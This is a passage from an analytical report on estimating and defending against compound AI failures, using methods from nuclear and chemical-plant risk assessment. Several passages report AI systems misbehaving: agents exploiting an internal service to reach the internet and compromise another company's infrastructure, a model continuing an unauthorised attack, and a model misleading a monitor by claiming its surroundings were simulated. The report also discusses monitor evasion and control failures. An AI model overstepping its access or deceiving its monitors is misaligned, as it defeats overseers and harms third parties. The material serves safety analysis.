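In every row, each safeguard fails one time in ten on average, so testing the safeguards one at a time would not distinguish the four cases. The second row shows that a war could make the chance of losing all three 15 times as high by weakening each of them, even if the safeguards don't affect one another.

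An analyst who had to give a single number might pick 0.01, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. That would look like a measurement, but nobody has measured the connection between these safeguards, let alone in a war. Reporting the range is more honest because its two ends have clear meanings. The analyst can then narrow it by asking experts how often the filter fails, how often the monitor fails when the filter has failed, and how often the response team fails when both have failed. Answers of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would give 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015. This is still guesswork, but answering the questions forces the experts to think about what the safeguards share.

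The chance of losing all three safeguards ranges from one in 1,000 if they fail independently to one in ten if they always fail together. Where it falls in that range affects a developer's decision only if the highest chance the developer will accept is also within the range. For example, the safeguards are inadequate at a limit of one in 10,000 even if they fail independently, and adequate at a limit of one in five even if they always fail together.

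The same reasoning applies to costs. Suppose the dangerous event happens once in ten years and causes a loss of 10,000 units if nothing stops it. The expected loss is then between 1 and 100 units a year, so a measure that halves the chance of losing all three safeguards saves between 0.5 and 50 units a year. The measure is worth buying if it costs 0.3 units a year but not if it costs 60. If it costs 10, it would make sense to investigate how the safeguards' failures are connected first.

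Adding a fourth safeguard is harder to justify without that investigation. A fourth that also fails one time in ten would save 0.9 units a year if all four failed independently, but nothing if it failed whenever the other three did.

### What could replace a fragility curve

Engineers could read a tank's failure probability off a curve in the chemical-plant calculations once they knew how strongly the ground had shaken. There is no such scale for a war or a misuse campaign. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems that lack scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but have not done it. OpenAI's missing monitors were a problem of the second kind, since it already used monitors elsewhere. The missing scale is a problem of the first kind, and there are three partial substitutes for it.

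#### Stress levels defined in words

An analyst could describe a few levels of stress and ask how well each safeguard would work at each one. The levels should refer to things that people can check, since "severe crisis" will mean something different to each expert. This is an invented example:

| Level | Specialist staff available | Suppliers | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | All working | Usual reviews |
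| Strained | Three-quarters | One responding slowly | Managers postpone some reviews |
| Crisis | Half | One unavailable | Managers may waive reviews |
| War | A quarter | Several unavailable | The government may overrule the company |

Some entries in such a table could lead to real measurements. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company could send realistic false alarms to its full team, then half of it, then a quarter, and count how often each group misses the deadline. If the groups missed it 2%, 10% and 45% of the time (again invented figures), the three rates would give a rough fragility curve for incident response, with the share of staff missing in place of ground acceleration.

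A single scale of levels can mislead because crises differ in kind as well as in severity. A cyberattack might disable a supplier without affecting staff, while mobilisation for war might do the opposite. Describing a crisis by its position in each column is safer than giving it one overall level.

#### Tests with one safeguard removed

Developers can also switch a safeguard off, or restore a missing one, and compare the results. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. Restoring the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That finding may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation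 with hindsight, and the next incident may differ.

Anthropic varied the stress on its models by restarting them partway through the original incidents and changing the evidence they saw. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 kept going as the signs of a real target grew clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Plotting how often a model continues against the strength of the evidence would give something close to a fragility curve for that model's alignment training.

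AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model, an advantage over engineers, who cannot break thousands of tanks to study how they fail. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, a developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate in the tested conditions is below one in 1,000. Those runs do not establish the failure rate in a different crisis.

Removing one safeguard at a time is also not enough to find a shared weakness. Three safeguards have eight possible on/off combinations, and six safeguards have 64. A developer that cannot test every combination should start with the pairs of safeguards that share a row in the table of dependencies.

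#### Exercises

Software tests cannot show whether a tired manager will stop a valuable project. OpenAI's staff saw the alert in June and traced its source, but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. An exercise could check this by giving similar evidence to staff who do not know the outcome, while half of their colleagues are away and the usual contractor does not answer the phone.

Exercises can also compare groups. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked teams to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Language models made little difference to their plans, although newer models might. A similar exercise could test safeguards by giving one group of responders a normal week and another a simulated border crisis, then comparing how many warnings each group missed. It would probably understate the effect of a real war, because people in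 an exercise know their families are safe. It would also produce too few results to estimate a probability precisely, but it could reveal that two teams were counting on the same person.

### "Dark speculation" and the insurers

These tests and exercises require people to invent crises. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main difficulty in analysing AI risk is that analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong, a problem that arises before any calculation. It also warns against inferring future dangers only from past ones.

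The proposal has three steps. First, one group writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Finally, decision-makers combine the estimates. The process repeats, so more events move from "never imagined" to "imagined but not yet observed".

Carpenter and colleagues model their approach on terrorism insurance in the United States, where the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario, a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction so that each insurer can work out which of its customers would be affected.

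A scenario for a compound AI failure could have the same level of detail. It might specify the date a border crisis begins, the number of security staff who leave for government service, the contractor that goes offline, and the fault already present in the AI system. An underwriter could then ask who would answer an alert at 3 a.m., which is more useful than asking for the probability of "AI catastrophe".

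The calculation starts from a standard insurance formula for the total loss X up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly frequency multiplied by the average loss. If a scenario happens once in 500 years and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year.

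In its simplest form, the formula assumes that the size of one loss does not affect the next. Compound failures break this assumption, since a second incident may cause a larger loss if the first has exhausted the people who would respond. Carpenter and colleagues present a more elaborate model, but the analyst can also simply treat the whole combination as one event with its own frequency and loss, as with heavy rain on fresh volcanic ash.

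They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters separate. This seems wise, because people who have worked for weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but cannot make it more probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect careful estimates to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency. However, they derive the benefits of their method from a mathematical model, and real underwriters might not agree with one another. If one estimated that the $50 billion scenario would happen once in 200 years and another estimated once in 5,000, their expected losses would be $250 million and $10 million a year.

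The comparison with terrorism also has limits. To answer the Atlanta question, insurers estimate only their losses from an attack and not its probability, but for AI the probability is the harder part to estimate. They can estimate the losses because they know what they insure and where it is. For a compound AI failure, they would need to know which safeguards share staff, models and suppliers, and developers may not want to tell them. Underwriters also have little experience pricing war, because most property and cyber insurance policies exclude it.

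## Hazards that respond to defences and to each other

The strongest objection to applying the engineers' methods to compound AI failures is that those methods usually start from hazards, such as earthquakes, that behave the same way whatever the defenders do. An attacker or a government planning a war may study a plant's defences and wait until its generators are out for maintenance. A misaligned AI system might also respond to the restrictions placed on it. OpenAI's agents, for example, had no permitted route to the internet, so they exploited flaws in an internal service to get there.

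### What an adversary does to the calculations

Engineers can treat the frequency of strong earthquakes as fixed, whatever they build, but the frequency of attacks on an AI system depends partly on its defences. If a company protects one of its AI systems better, attackers may turn to another, so the number of attacks on the first system can fall without making anyone safer.

An attacker can also choose to strike when a safeguard is weakest. If a monitor is out of service for one week a year, about one in 52 randomly timed attacks will fall in that week. An attacker who knows the schedule can time every attack for that week.

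This makes it dangerous to drop combinations because they seem rare. Suppose that once in ten years a border crisis leaves an AI company without monitoring for a week, and that once in twenty years a capable group attacks the company. If the two are independent, the screening formula used at Petten gives

0.1 × 0.05 × 168/8760 ≈ 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

or about once in 10,000 years. But if the group attacks just as seldom and always waits for such a crisis, the frequency is 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years. Defenders who dismissed the combination as too rare would also be less prepared for it, which would make it more attractive.

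Hazard researchers have mostly left adversaries out of their methods. Gill and Malamud's (2017) *Hazard Interrelationship Matrix (Anthropogenic Processes)* sets 18 types of human process against 21 natural hazards, but defines the processes as "intentional, non-malicious human activities". A mining company may cause a landslide, but it does not look for the slope where one would kill the most people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, have historically been a separate domain from security cases.

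An analyst could add a row for attackers to an interaction matrix, and its cells would still show what attackers can affect. But any estimate of how likely those effects are might go out of date as soon as the defences changed.

### The argument over terrorism

Risk analysts have argued about this before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States created a Department of Homeland Security, and national laboratories proposed that it use PRA to assess terrorism. In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues defended a formula of this kind:

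risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences if it does.

They saw no fundamental difference between judging these probabilities and judging those of natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers do their own research and may even read the defender's research.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacker then chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be right because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

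Keeping the estimates secret would not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, a terrorist can attempt attack A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

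A conventional analyst would expect the terrorist to choose B and would spend the whole budget there. But the terrorist may be able to find out in advance whether B would work, and try A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the budget saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn. The same figures give these expected deaths:

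| What the attacker can find out | All on A | All on B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes, as Brown and Cox do, that an attacker who finds that both would work chooses A.

When the defender doesn't know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case. Here that means splitting the budget, which keeps expected deaths at or below 144,000 in every row. But if the attacker can learn nothing, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B. The choice also depends on which rows the defender thinks to include.

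Brown and Cox's own figures don't support their conclusion that the risk is lowest in the last row. They argue that the attacker sometimes learns that neither attack would work and gives up. This does reduce the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead now succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is therefore 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can learn nothing.

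People attacking computer systems can do this sort of research with little effort. In the campaign against Ukrainian organisations, AI agents rewrote the hackers' malware until security products no longer detected it.

#### When past attacks point to the wrong defence

A long record of attacks might seem to help, but it can mislead too. Brown and Cox invent one in which some of the attackers are an elite and the rest are ordinary:

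| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite group nearly always chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If this pushes attackers from A to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

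A misuse filter's record could mislead in the same way. A filter that has blocked 99% of dangerous requests may have faced mostly amateurs, and that figure would be weak evidence of how it would perform against an intelligence service in wartime.

#### The reply, and how far it succeeds

Ezell and Collins (2011) defended the formula in *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer their main objections in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. Ezell and Collins also objected that "toy examples" do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

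Ezell and Collins also pointed to an American system for predicting international crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. According to an evaluation that Brown and Cox quote, very simple models came close to such targets by relying on recent events and fixed facts such as a country's population. But a model that only projects recent events forward will miss the start and end of every conflict.

Brown and Cox make the stronger logical argument. Their examples show that the formula can recommend the wrong defence even if the experts are well calibrated, but they do not show how often this happens. Ezell and Collins were right to ask whether the alternative would work for thousands of targets, because someone would have to work out what attackers might know about each. Brown and Cox respond that nobody has shown that the formula does better than chance.

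Being unable to predict new conflicts is especially damaging when analysing compound AI failures. If crises weaken the safeguards, an analyst most needs to know when a crisis will begin.

### Causes that run in both directions

A conflict could hasten the deployment of AI systems, and an accident involving one of those systems could worsen the conflict, whereas a reactor meltdown cannot cause an earthquake. The evidence for both links between conflict and AI is thin. In the interaction matrix, the first is only partly documented and the second is only argued.

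An event tree cannot represent a loop in which a border crisis leads to an AI system being deployed with less testing, the deployment leads to an AI accident, and the accident feeds back into the crisis. The tree starts from one event and only branches forward, so a branch that reaches the accident cannot return to the crisis. The analyst could add a second crisis after the accident, but that would need its own accident, and the tree would never end.

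Bayesian networks have the same difficulty. They are diagrams of boxes and arrows in which the probability of each box depends on the boxes that point to it. A standard network cannot contain a loop, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts.

Dividing time into steps removes the loop. The boxes become "crisis in January", "accident in January", "crisis in February" and so on, and every arrow points forward in time.

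Suppose that a crisis has a 50% chance of continuing into the next month, or 90% if an AI accident happens. If the chance of an accident is 5% in each month of crisis, the chance that the crisis continues is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.52.

The average crisis then lasts 1/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 2.1 months, hardly longer than the 2 months it would last if accidents had no effect on it. If hurried deployment raises the monthly chance of an accident to 50%, the chance of the crisis continuing becomes 0.7. The average crisis then lasts 3.3 months and includes 1.7 accidents, compared with 1 if accidents did not prolong it. The loop does serious damage only if both links are strong, so it makes sense to estimate them roughly before building an elaborate model.

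Each added time step requires more estimates. If every month can be calm or in crisis, with or without an accident, a year has 4¹², or almost 17 million, possible histories. The calculation stays small only if next month depends on this month alone, as it does in the example. Jackson and colleagues say that building such changes into a model is feasible but adds considerable uncertainty. Alternatives include replacing simple models often or simulating how attackers and defenders react to one another. The workshop's participants doubted that the field had enough resources to keep up.

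### Looking for unsafe decisions instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) avoids some of these problems because it does not begin with a chain of failures. It treats an accident as a loss of control, in which someone or something responsible for keeping a system safe gives the wrong command, gives it at the wrong time or gives none. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

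1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the system itself, such as an AI agent sending out secret code, and not the outside event that caused it.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask how each command could become unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

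Mylius applies the method to an imagined AI company that uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it can be trusted. The agent can read the company's secret code and use the internet. A "Blue Team" of developers maintains the monitoring and can shut the agent down. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of problem | Example for the shutdown command |
|---|---|
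| Not given | The agent sends out code and the team does not shut it down |
| Given when it does harm | The team shuts the agent down when nothing has happened |
| Given at the wrong time | The team delays the shutdown after an attempt to send out code |
| Lasts for the wrong time | The agent stays off long after the team has fixed the problem |

Mylius then asks why the team might delay. In one scenario, the team detects the attempt, but the company is racing to finish important research and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and the managers underestimate the harm a leak would do. The agent keeps running and the code escapes, even though the alarm and the shutdown switch both worked.

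A list of broken components would miss this, and so would a fault tree that gave the switch a small, fixed chance of failing. Mylius adds that the delay sets a precedent for overriding security rules when business is urgent, creating a loop in which each override makes the next one easier. War could strengthen the loop if a government also wanted the research finished.

A similar delay happened in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test that had triggered a security alert. OpenAI attributes this to misjudging how serious the activity was, not to commercial pressure, so the delay matches the unsafe command better than it matches Mylius's explanation.

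STPA is part of a wider approach called STAMP, which also includes a method for investigating accidents. Mylius cites a 2016 study by Uesako that applied STAMP to Fukushima. The isolation condenser at Unit 1 shows why the approach suits that accident. The operators were following their procedures when they stopped the condenser. About half an hour later the flood cut the power. The operators then needed the condenser's valves open but could not see whether they were. An analyst would have had a good chance of finding this danger by asking what the operators would do without feedback, but might have missed it by asking only whether the condenser could break.

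The method also suits the analysis of adversaries, because it assumes the worst plausible surroundings and does not require an estimate of how often attacks will happen. But it does not estimate how often failures occur, so it cannot show whether a delayed shutdown matters more than a faulty filter. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide where data are scarce.

The published example also uses an imagined company and traces only four unsafe commands to their causes. Better evidence of usefulness comes from Google, though it concerns keeping services running rather than AI. Two engineers there worked part-time for five months on an analysis. Google says the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start.

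### When resilience wears away first

Dividing time into steps works best when the present state contains everything that matters, but some dangers build up too slowly for anyone to record them as events. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could gradually erode society's resilience, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. An analyst who looked only at the final shock would miss most of the cause.

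Suppose a country's institutions can handle a crisis of size 100. Small AI incidents reduce that capacity by 5 a year, and repairs restore 3. A crisis of size 59 occurs once in 50 years on average. For the first 20 years the country can cope with it, and an analyst who checked the record would find no collapse. In the twenty-first year the capacity falls to 58, and from then on the yearly chance of collapse is about 2%, though crises have become neither larger nor more frequent.

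The result in this example depends on each incident doing more damage (5) than is repaired afterwards (3). If each incident prompted repairs worth 6, the country would grow more resilient. Some incidents lead to improvements, as when Anthropic strengthened its monitoring after the 2025 espionage campaign. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a claim about whether damage or repair happens faster. An analyst could test parts of it by tracking, for instance, whether security teams clear their backlog of alerts between emergencies.

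### Why some analysts adapt PRA anyway

Jackson and colleagues make a more basic objection, that classical PRA assumes analysts can specify most ways of failing in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a reactor with known parts and operating limits. A general-purpose AI system can do many things its developers never listed, in places they did not foresee, and its errors may look like correct answers. A risk model that covers only some scenarios will tend to give a lower bound on the total risk. Analysts also cannot check their predictions against a record, as they can for floods, because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

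Even so, Jackson and colleagues want to keep the method and improve it. They call the version of PRA that Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI "robust and defensible", because it records its assumptions and starts from a system's features instead of a history of failures. Wisakanto is also an author of the workshop report, so this endorsement is not independent.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give a fuller defence. They accept that data are sparse and AI changes quickly, and conclude that analysts should keep updating their models with test results and incidents. They argue that scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh one measure against another. They also found that all five industries they compared, from nuclear power to finance, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events.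 Such a guarantee would help against an adversary because it would hold however often the adversary tried. But Touzet and colleagues concede that developers cannot yet give strong guarantees for today's opaque AI systems.

These replies handle gaps in analysts' knowledge better than they handle adversaries who adapt. One of the leading methods that Jackson and colleagues describe combines how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do, which is close to the formula Brown and Cox criticised. Updating the estimates helps only if analysts can do it faster than attackers adapt.

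Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several different models. The models might give different estimates of the total damage but identify the same safeguard as most valuable, which may be all a decision-maker needs. A shared result is reassuring if the models make different assumptions about how attackers will respond. If they all leave the response out, they could all identify the wrong safeguard, just as the combined record of elite and ordinary attackers pointed to the wrong defence.

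## Choosing safeguards and preparing the response

Even a rough risk calculation can show an operator what to change. The IAEA's *Consideration of External Hazards in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* sets out a procedure for nuclear plants in which analysts estimate how often a hazard would damage a reactor core and which equipment contributes most to that frequency. If the result does not meet the national safety criteria, the operator has to study changes to equipment or procedures.

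For hazards that threaten only one reactor, analysts first make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and stop if even that meets the criteria. When the IAEA published the procedure in 2018, nobody had developed such a shortcut for hazards that could strike several reactors, so these need a detailed calculation for the whole site.

The whole-site figure affects what the operator should buy. Suppose that each of six reactors has a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. If their accidents are independent, an accident will damage one core about once in 17,000 years, and almost never all six at once. If the only cause is a flood that reaches all six, accidents will happen once in 100,000 years, but each will damage six cores. The figure for each reactor is the same in both cases, but the first site needs one spare pump, while the second needs six pumps and enough people to connect them.

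### What changed at nuclear plants after 2011

In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered operators to prepare for an event that cuts off all alternating current and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site. The industry calls its response FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases:

1. Operators cool the reactors with installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
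2. They connect portable pumps and generators, which they keep on site but protected from the hazards that could disable the installed ones.
3. They bring in more equipment from two national stores, in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver within 24 hours.

A site with two reactors keeps three sets of the main portable equipment, so it can lose one set and still supply both reactors. The plans also include alternative connection points in case the primary ones are under water or rubble.

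FLEX starts from the loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause. It can therefore help with combinations of hazards that no analyst listed, if the portable equipment survives and people can move it.

No American reactor has yet had to rely on FLEX in the kind of accident it was designed for, so the evidence comes from inspections, equipment tests and expert estimates. Industry data show that portable pumps and generators fail more often than installed ones, and crews have to drive, lift and connect them in conditions that are hard to rehearse. The NRC's commissioners also disagreed about which hazards the equipment must survive. When they made FLEX a permanent rule in 2019, they voted 3–2 not to require protection against the recalculated floods and earthquakes at each site. The rule refers to the hazards in the plant's original design, and the majority preferred to deal with any larger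 ones plant by plant. As a result, one flood might still disable both the installed equipment and the portable equipment meant to replace it.

France relies more on fixed equipment. Its regulator required the power company EDF to give each plant a "hardened safety core", a small set of systems that should survive hazards well beyond those the plant was designed for. Each reactor received an extra diesel generator in its own reinforced building, and the plants are also adding water supplies and crisis centres. A rapid-response force with four regional bases brings people and portable equipment to any plant within 24 hours.

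The extra generators require less work from an exhausted crew than portable ones, but they took longer to provide. EDF finished installing them about two years after the original deadline. They can also fail if a hazard exceeds the new design level, so the rapid-response force is still necessary.

### Why a third generator may not help

Redundancy means having more of the same safeguard, while diversity means having safeguards that differ in kind or location, such as generators that use different cooling or stand on different ground. In *Natech risk management*, their guidance for industrial operators, Necci and Krausmann (2022) warn that natural hazards can defeat redundancy.

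Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in ten years through ordinary faults. It has two generators in its basement, and each fails 2% of the time. Suppose also that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and fills the basement. The plant will lose all power with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.00104 a year.

The operator can add a third generator to the basement or keep a portable one on a nearby hill. The portable one is much less reliable, because the crew fails to connect or start it 20% of the time.

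| Third generator | Total power losses a year from ordinary faults | From floods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| Identical, in the basement | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |
| Portable, on the hill | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Portable, but fails in 80% of floods | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The identical generator cuts the frequency by only 4%. The portable one cuts it to a fifth, although it is ten times as likely to fail. But most of that benefit disappears in the last row, where the flood also covers the road down from the hill.

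Planners should write safety goals in terms of events, because a "failure" can mean either one machine breaking or one event that disables several. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal that planners might set. Two generators in the same basement meet this goal if a failure means one machine breaking, but not if a flood that disables both counts as a single failure.

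### Planning for help that arrives late

Most emergency plans for chemical sites rely on outside help. In a Natech accident, floodwater or fallen trees may block the road, and Necci and Krausmann point out that this can trap the site's staff as well as delay responders. Floodwater can also carry chemicals over a wide area, and some otherwise harmless substances give off toxic or flammable vapours when wet. By the time a delayed fire crew arrives, the accident may be different from the one it planned for.

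An operator can start by comparing how long the site can cope alone with how long help would take to arrive in a disaster. If the site's firefighting foam lasts two hours and a fire crew normally arrives in 20 minutes, the supply seems ample. But if the crew would need five hours after an earthquake, the foam would run out three hours before they arrived.

Overloaded responders are harder to plan for because no single site's plan shows the problem. Suppose four plants each rely on the same two foam trucks. Each plan works if only that plant catches fire, but if an earthquake starts fires at all four, two plants will have no truck. Only an authority that checks all the region's plans together will notice the shortage.

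The public's options depend on what the first disaster has damaged:

| | Buildings safe | Buildings unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Roads open | Evacuate or stay indoors | Evacuate |
| Roads blocked | Stay indoors | Neither is safe |

In the last case, it is too late to plan once a toxic cloud is on its way. If a flood is coming, the operator can shut the plant down and the authorities can move people while the roads are still open. An earthquake gives almost no warning, so the remaining choices are to store less of the substance or build a shelter strong enough for both hazards.

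The European Union's Seveso III Directive requires operators of the most hazardous sites it covers to include natural causes, such as earthquakes and floods, in their safety reports. A 2012 study by Krausmann and Baranzini found that a lack of guidance on assessing these risks could leave operators' measures incomplete. Necci and Krausmann, who cite that study, published their own guidance ten years later, partly to fill the gap.

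### AI safeguards that do not share a model or supplier

A backup generator on a hill can still supply power when a flood disables equipment below. The AI counterpart is a safeguard that still works when the usual model or supplier fails. Buying a second monitoring model from another company removes one shared dependency, but the two models may still have learned from similar data and so make similar mistakes.

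A developer can test this by running the existing monitor and each candidate for a second monitor on the same 1,000 recorded attacks. Suppose the existing monitor misses 100 of them. The first candidate misses 150, including 80 that the existing monitor also misses. The second candidate, which has a different design, misses 300, but only 35 of those are attacks that the existing monitor also misses. The second candidate is the better choice because fewer attacks would get past both monitors, but a developer who compared only overall scores would choose the first.

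Some safeguards don't need a model. A computer with no physical connection to the internet stays offline even if a model produces a convincing argument that its surroundings are a simulation, as one did when it misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Passwords that expire after an hour and fixed spending limits work similarly. But people can misconfigure these safeguards, as Anthropic and its contractor did with the internet connection in their tests. A second contractor would help catch such mistakes, unless it copied the first one's set-up.

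### Who can stop a system in a crisis

The chain of command can fail even when equipment works, and a cooling plan should not depend on someone being willing to disobey orders. On 12 March 2011, a TEPCO executive at the Japanese prime minister's office told the manager of Fukushima Daiichi to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 because the government had not yet approved it. The manager announced that he was stopping but had quietly told his staff to continue.

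The equivalent for AI is to decide in advance who may stop a system without asking permission. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a serious alarm makes stopping the default. This is sensible when a pause costs much less than a missed attack. For example, if a pause costs $2 million and a missed attack costs $200 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real.

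If other people depend on an AI system, switching it off may be as dangerous as leaving it on. A system that helps to run a power grid may pose this problem, just as a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. The grid operator then needs staff who can run the grid by hand and who get regular practice. In wartime, a government that depends on a system may also forbid the company to stop it. The company can't solve that alone, but it can agree with the government beforehand on who decides and what evidence would justify a stop.

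Public rules on AI incidents focus more on reporting them than on stopping them. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days may be soon enough for learning from an accident, but it is far too long for a government that has to decide whether a foreign state is attacking it.

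### The US–China incident channel

Any warning between governments depends on what companies tell them. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

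In November the channel was still a plan, and none of the accounts cited here describes it in use. On the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct line for serious incidents and that he expected them to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the next talks to the 27th, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as due that month.

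The presidents also met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent referred to "major" military actions, so the understanding might not cover a naval drone that strays into foreign waters, even though such a mistake could lead to major military action.

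#### What would count as an incident

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an alert might follow whenever an autonomous AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warnings but probably many more of them, and staff would have the least time to sort through them during a crisis.

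Triolo adds that both governments would first need to require reports from their own companies. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this would not be enough, because OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were responsible and could not have told the US government the cause any sooner.

The other government also has to believe the message. Suppose that half of all AI intrusions from a rival state are accidents. The rival reports 90% of its accidents, but would also claim an accident after half of its deliberate attacks. When a message arrives, the chance that it is true is

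0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) ≈ 64%.

If the rival had to send technical logs, and could fake them after only one attack in ten, the chance would rise to 90%. But sharing logs may expose how a model works or how a company detects intruders. Triolo says the channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how it protects sensitive information. The two governments would do best to agree in peacetime on which records they would share.

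A government may also leave a call unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. Regular test messages between technical staff might make a reply more likely, though political leaders could still forbid one. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts that relations currently allow much more than the September agreement. He still thinks talks could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

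### Can extra safeguards make things worse?

Every safeguard costs money and adds something that can break. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted in 1966 after a metal plate that its builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra safeguards can also lead people to check less carefully, because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and to take more risks, because they feel protected. An engineer who approves an AI system's changes might read them faster if she knows that two monitors will also check them.

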